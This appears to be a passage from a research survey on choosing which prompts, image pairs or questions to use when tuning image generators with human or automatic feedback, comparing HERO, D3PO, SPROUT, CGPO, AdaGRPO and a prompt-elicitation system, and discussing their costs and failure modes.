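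*Mind the Gap* (Eisenhardt, Jeong and Buettner, 2026) examines why active learning might fail when a model receives two kinds of input. In one test, each example combined a small photograph with a handwritten digit, and either was enough to identify the class. Each model's score was its accuracy summed over the labelling rounds. With many labels and random selection, the model scored 8.91 with both inputs, 8.81 with the digit alone and 5.10 with the photograph alone. It had learned mainly from the digits because they were easier. Hiding one of the inputs at random during training raised the photograph score from 4.23 to 5.10.

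None of the six active selection rules, including two designed for multiple inputs, beat random choice on the photographs. Random choice was also competitive with the active rules on medical records that combined blood tests with heart recordings. Active selection helped when one of two images was missing from 90% of examples, where an entropy rule scored 5.45 on the rarer image, compared with 1.01 for random choice. All the tasks were classification, and the networks were much smaller than today's vision-language models.

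A model's reliance on one kind of input could also mislead a rule for selecting preference pairs. If a vision-language model scores answers mostly on how well they read, it will score the polished description of the kayaker with the invented helmet much higher than the alternative. A rule that selects uncertain pairs would skip this one because the gap between the scores is large, so nobody would correct the mistake. A rule that selects pairs with large gaps might include it, but would also include many pairs in which the polished answer is better.

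### The missing test on image and video preferences

Searches of preprints found no study that tunes an image or video model on pairs that an algorithm selected and people then labelled. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest published studies differ from that design in at least one way.

*UniFL* (2024) tuned an image generator with feedback from a reward model, favouring varied prompts that described more relationships. With randomly chosen prompts, the generator quickly overfitted to the reward model, while the selected prompts gave better-looking images. This supports choosing varied prompts, but it doesn't show that selection reduces the number of human labels needed.

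Researchers who measure image quality have long chosen which pairs people should compare. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023) describes two methods: ASAP, which favours images close in quality, and Hybrid-MST, which estimates how much each comparison would reveal under the Bradley–Terry model. *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) describes a third that also accounts for whether people can reliably see the difference. These methods deal with real human vision, but they use the answers to score a fixed set of images accurately, not to train a generator.

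*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) chooses informative questions to ask someone using an image generator. The answers help work out what that person wants and write a better prompt, but they don't change the generator.

A developer could run a first test without hiring annotators by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and revealing only those for the pairs that a selection rule picks. Pick-a-Pic is large enough, but it normally has only one user's choice for each pair, so the test couldn't measure what share of the revealed labels went to pairs that people disagree on. HPDv3 would suit this better because 9 to 19 people judged each pair, but the test would need to use the individual votes and include the pairs that the dataset's builders removed for lack of agreement.

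## Experiments on choosing what to generate before asking for feedback

The algorithms in the previous section mostly chose among existing outputs to save annotation. When developers tune an image generator on its own new images, they have to generate the images before they can choose among them, and this takes a lot of time. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) found in *SPROUT* that generating and scoring images took 56% of the time when they tuned SD1.5. Each round used 8 prompts with 24 images apiece, so 100 rounds needed 19,200 images. Their pool held 50,000 prompts, so making even one trial image for each would have required more than two and a half times as many images as the entire training run.

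An algorithm therefore has to assess most prompts without generating images from them. Suppose the prompt is "a red cup to the left of an open book". If the generator places the cup correctly in half of its images, it can learn from comparing the good images with the bad ones. If it always succeeds or always fails, all 24 images get the same score and it learns nothing from that round.

### Live feedback from one person

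Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, introduced D3PO, an early method for tuning a generator on people's choices between two images, without a reward model. Updating the whole denoising path at once would have taken more than 100 GB of GPU memory, so D3PO treats each denoising step as a separate decision. It reduced deformed hands and bodies, but Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, report that it needed 5,000 to 10,000 judgements per task.

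HERO, their alternative, tunes SD1.5 on one prompt at a time. In each round, one person marks every image in a batch as good or bad and picks the best. A small network then learns a representation in which the good images are closer to the best one than the bad images are. If S is the similarity between two images in this representation, the loss for a good and a bad image is

max(0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5)

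This is zero once the good image is more similar to the best one by at least 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would be correct for distances.) Each image's reward is its similarity to the best one, so two images the person marked as good can receive different rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to repeat the denoising steps that led to high rewards.

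HERO also chooses what to generate next. It starts half of the next batch from noise close to the noise that produced the best image, and the other half from noise close to that of the good images.

Graded rewards seem to help. On a prompt about a narcissus reflected in water, 91% of images succeeded with HERO's graded rewards, compared with 78% when every good image received a reward of 1 and every bad image received 0.

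#### How much feedback HERO saved

The only comparison with D3PO used the prompt "1 hand". After 1,152 judgements, 34.2% of the hands HERO generated looked normal, up from 11.9% before tuning. D3PO had reached 33.3% with 5,000 judgements, more than four times as many. Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's result from the D3PO paper, so different people probably judged the two sets of hands.

HERO's abstract also gives a figure of about 500 judgements, but that figure comes from four other tasks on which D3PO was not tested. The table shows success rates for these tasks. DreamBooth, an older method, tunes the generator on the person's four favourite images. The PickScore column gives results for reinforcement learning with that reward model and no new human feedback.

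| Prompt | Before tuning | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO, 512 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41.2% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

HERO did best on every task, but having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt, which requires no feedback or tuning, sometimes came close. On the mountain task, this raised the success rate to 93.8%.

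HERO's results also depend on the starting noise, as well as the tuned model. Its final images start from noise near that stored from approved examples, while an ordinary user would start from random noise. Hiranaka and colleagues recommend keeping the stored noise for later use, so this is a fair test of the complete system. To show how much the model itself learned, they would also need to report its success rate from random noise.

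#### One person's taste

For each of the four tasks, three people gave feedback in separate runs, and each person then judged the results of all methods for their own run. This tests whether the generator learned what that person wanted, but not whether anyone else would agree. For example, someone who overlooks a second rose in the vase would reward the mistake during tuning and accept it again in the test.

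The generator can also learn preferences that the prompt doesn't mention. On the mountain task, one person liked green scenery and another liked snow. Each person's tuned generator, together with its stored noise, carried that preference over to a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop. This is useful for people tuning private copies, but if a developer released one of these models to everyone, a single annotator's taste in landscapes would affect users who had asked only for mountains.

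HERO may also reward accidental features, because it measures similarity to a single image. If the image chosen as best happens to show a rose in a white vase, other images with white vases could earn a higher reward. The experiments did not test this.

Tuning on pooled preferences can also make a model less likely to produce what was requested. Tuning with PickScore lowered the success rate for mountains seen from a train window. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that most people prefer a landscape without a window in the way, so the reward model favored images that didn't match the request.

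### Predicting which prompts are worth generating

HERO starts with one prompt, while most developers have thousands to choose from. Three methods from 2026 select prompts for reinforcement learning that compares several images of the same prompt. Each image's training signal is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The generator becomes more likely to produce images with positive advantages.

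#### Making a trial image

The most direct way to judge a prompt is to try it. In each round, *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) draws ten candidate prompts, generates one image for each, and scores the images with a reward model. It keeps the prompt whose image scored closest to a running average of recent scores, then generates 12 training images for it. This adds ten trial images to every 12 training images, but the trials run in parallel and don't require a training step, so each round takes only about 20% longer.

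In a preliminary experiment on the generator FLUX.1-dev, training on the highest-scoring prompts severely harmed performance. The lowest-scoring prompts barely beat random choice, and those in the middle did clearly better. With HPSv2 as the training reward, Bu and colleagues' selection rule raised the score on a different reward model, HPSv3, from 14.44 with random prompts to 14.78. Also comparing each image with the running average raised it to 14.89.

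The rule assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable. As explained in the first section, preference pairs only compare outputs for the same prompt, so a middling score may reflect the subject of the prompt rather than its difficulty. The results suggest the scores were comparable enough to be useful here. Even so, one image can't show whether the rest of the group will vary.

#### Using earlier results

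*Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (CGPO; Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating trial images by recording how much the rewards varied the last few times each prompt was used. On a pass-or-fail test, the variance is highest when half the images pass. CGPO favours prompts with high variance and slowly raises the probability of choosing neglected prompts. It also gives extra weight to categories in which the generator scores poorly.

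Li and colleagues tested CGPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using GenEval's automatic checks for objects, counts, colours and positions as the reward. CGPO took 160 GPU-hours to match the peak score of training with random prompts, half the time random prompts needed. Its final score was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for random prompts. Among counting prompts, it shifted from scenes with three or four objects early in training to scenes with nine or ten later, without information about which prompts were harder.

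CGPO has no information about a prompt until it has used it. This matters less in a long training run. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 48 prompts for more than 2,300 steps, enough to use each of 50,000 prompts about twice. In the test by Hu and colleagues, 100 rounds of 8 prompts covered at most 1.6% of the pool, so CGPO was choosing almost at random.

#### Predicting from the text

SPROUT uses the prompts it has already tried to make predictions about the others. After each round, it measures how strongly each prompt's images pushed on the generator:

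utility = log(size of the prompt's gradient / median size in the batch)

A prompt whose gradient is twice as large as the median has a utility of 0.69, and one whose gradient is half as large has a utility of −0.69. Measuring this requires no extra images because training already computes the gradient. A simple regression then predicts utility from a numerical representation of the prompt's text, so it can score all 50,000 prompts after being fitted to only a few.

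SPROUT is more likely to accept prompts with higher predicted utility, but it can accept any prompt. It caps each prediction at 0.6, rescales the predictions to run from 0 to 1, and uses the result as the probability of accepting a prompt, with a minimum of 0.1. If predictions run from −0.4 to the cap, a prompt with a predicted utility of 0.1 has a 50% chance of acceptance each time the algorithm considers it.

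The table gives GenEval results for SD1.5, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the scores for prompts that ask for two objects and prompts that ask for a particular number of objects.

| Prompt selection | Score after 100 rounds | Rounds to match random choice | Two objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.426 | – | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.470 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
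| CGPO | 0.475 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| SPROUT | 0.483 | 44 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

On the average learning curve, SPROUT reached random choice's final score in 44% as many rounds, and selection added only 5% to 7% to the time per round. The saving varied across the three runs, in which SPROUT needed 39%, 60% and 85% as many rounds as random choice to reach random choice's best score. SPROUT led over the course of training, but the final scores are too close to show that it produces a better generator. It also led under four reward models that were not used in training.

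Measuring the gradient may not be essential. When Hu and colleagues had the text predictor predict reward variance instead, the method needed about 56% of the rounds to match random choice and finished at 0.493, slightly above SPROUT. With 16 prompts per round, the variance version was slightly ahead on most measures, and SPROUT's gain over random choice on GenEval was no longer statistically clear. The more important advance over CGPO is probably being able to make predictions about untried prompts. So far, the evidence comes from one small, old generator and one type of reward.

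#### Why this doesn't yet save human labels

An automatic checker scored every image in the SPROUT experiments, so the method saved generation time rather than human work. If people had scored the images instead, a full run would have required 19,200 judgements. Even if selection reduced that to 44%, the remaining 8,400 or so would be more than 16 times as many as HERO used for one of its four tasks. The two methods solve different problems, however, since HERO tuned the generator for only one prompt, while SPROUT aimed to improve it on thousands.

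Human mistakes could also mislead SPROUT. Suppose all 24 images for a prompt are equally good, but an annotator marks five of them as bad. The rewards now vary, and dividing by their standard deviation turns these mistakes into a full-strength training signal. The prompt would look useful, and the algorithm would select more like it. CGPO would have the same problem, since it looks for variation in rewards. As with preference pairs, repeating some of the labels would help reveal the mistakes.

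### Asking what the user wants

The questions in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, which the previous section mentioned, are also chosen to save human effort. Someone might begin with "an app icon for hiking". A language model imagines many detailed versions of that request and proposes questions about features on which they differ. The system then asks the question with the highest value of

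importance of the feature × uncertainty about the answer

where uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted answers. If a mountain, a backpack, a boot and a trail are equally likely as the main element, the entropy is 1.39. If the mountain has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is only 0.17, and the question is probably not worth asking. The user sees an example image for each option and clicks on one. The examples share the same random seed, which helps keep everything else in them similar.

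In a study with 128 people, half used this system and half wrote their own prompts, for up to 15 minutes. Participants gave four ratings, each out of 7, of how well the system helped them get what they had in mind. The four ratings added up to an average of 21.8 with the questions and 18.2 without them, an increase of 19.8%. People who used the system answered an average of about 11 questions and found 53% of them useful.

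The comparison group in the study received no questions, so the results support asking questions but don't show that the formula chooses them well. A separate test with simulated users included a version in which a language model asked questions without the formula. On professional design tasks, similarity to the target image was 0.47 for the original prompt, 0.60 with questions asked without the formula, and 0.61 with the formula. Nearly all of the gain on this measure therefore came from asking questions, although the version with the formula reached good results in fewer rounds.

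The answers could also provide preference data, because each click records a choice between images that are meant to differ in one named feature. The researchers did not use the clicks to tune a generator. Even this method has to generate an image for every option before it receives feedback.

### What can go wrong in these loops

#### Narrower outputs and narrower training

HERO's images for a given prompt became slightly less varied after tuning. This is partly intended, since the person is asking for something specific, but starting new images from the noise of approved ones may reduce variety further. Hiranaka and colleagues draw only half of each batch from the best image's noise because relying on it entirely made early training unstable.

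Selecting prompts too greedily can do more damage. When Hu and colleagues predicted reward variance and always took the eight highest-scoring prompts, the GenEval score collapsed from 0.426 to below 0.001 in one of three runs. Accepting prompts at random, using the same kind of predictions, never caused a collapse. However, as the table above shows, even SPROUT's usual version ended with a lower counting score than the untuned generator, a loss not visible in the average score, while random choice raised the counting score slightly.

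Faster learning can also make a flaw in the reward more damaging. When Bu and colleagues rewarded images only for their HPSv2 score, a CLIP measure of how well the images matched the prompt fell from 0.390 to 0.375 with random prompts and to 0.368 with AdaGRPO. The decline disappeared when they replaced HPSv2 with HPSv3 and added CLIP to the reward.

#### Tired annotators

None of these studies measured whether people's judgements get worse during such a loop, so that remains conjecture. At three seconds per image, HERO's 512 judgements would take about 26 minutes and its 1,152 judgements of hands almost an hour. The person also has to wait between batches. For hands, Hiranaka and colleagues cut the training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half by updating only the last few denoising steps.

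The closest evidence comes from the prompt study, where participants who answered questions did not report a significantly different workload from those who wrote prompts. A few found the series of questions rather long or wanted to skip some. Workload ratings after a short session can't show whether people become careless after an hour. Researchers could test this by showing some early images again near the end of a long session. Mistakes would matter more in HERO than in an ordinary dataset, because one careless choice of the best image affects the rewards for its whole batch and the starting noise for half of the next batch.

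#### Feedback that fits only one model

Feedback from these loops may also be hard to reuse. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this as a trade-off of D3PO, which needs preference data for the tuning itself, whereas a developer can reuse a reward model for new prompts and further rounds of tuning.

HERO's stored noise is probably even less portable, because the same noise generally produces a different picture in a different generator. The human labels could stay useful for longer. A judgement that one image has a single blue rose and another has three remains true when the generator changes, and a new reward model could learn from it. But the labelled images come from one generator and increasingly resemble what one person liked, so they may contain few examples of the mistakes a newer generator makes. None of these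 studies tested whether feedback collected for one generator helped to tune its successor.
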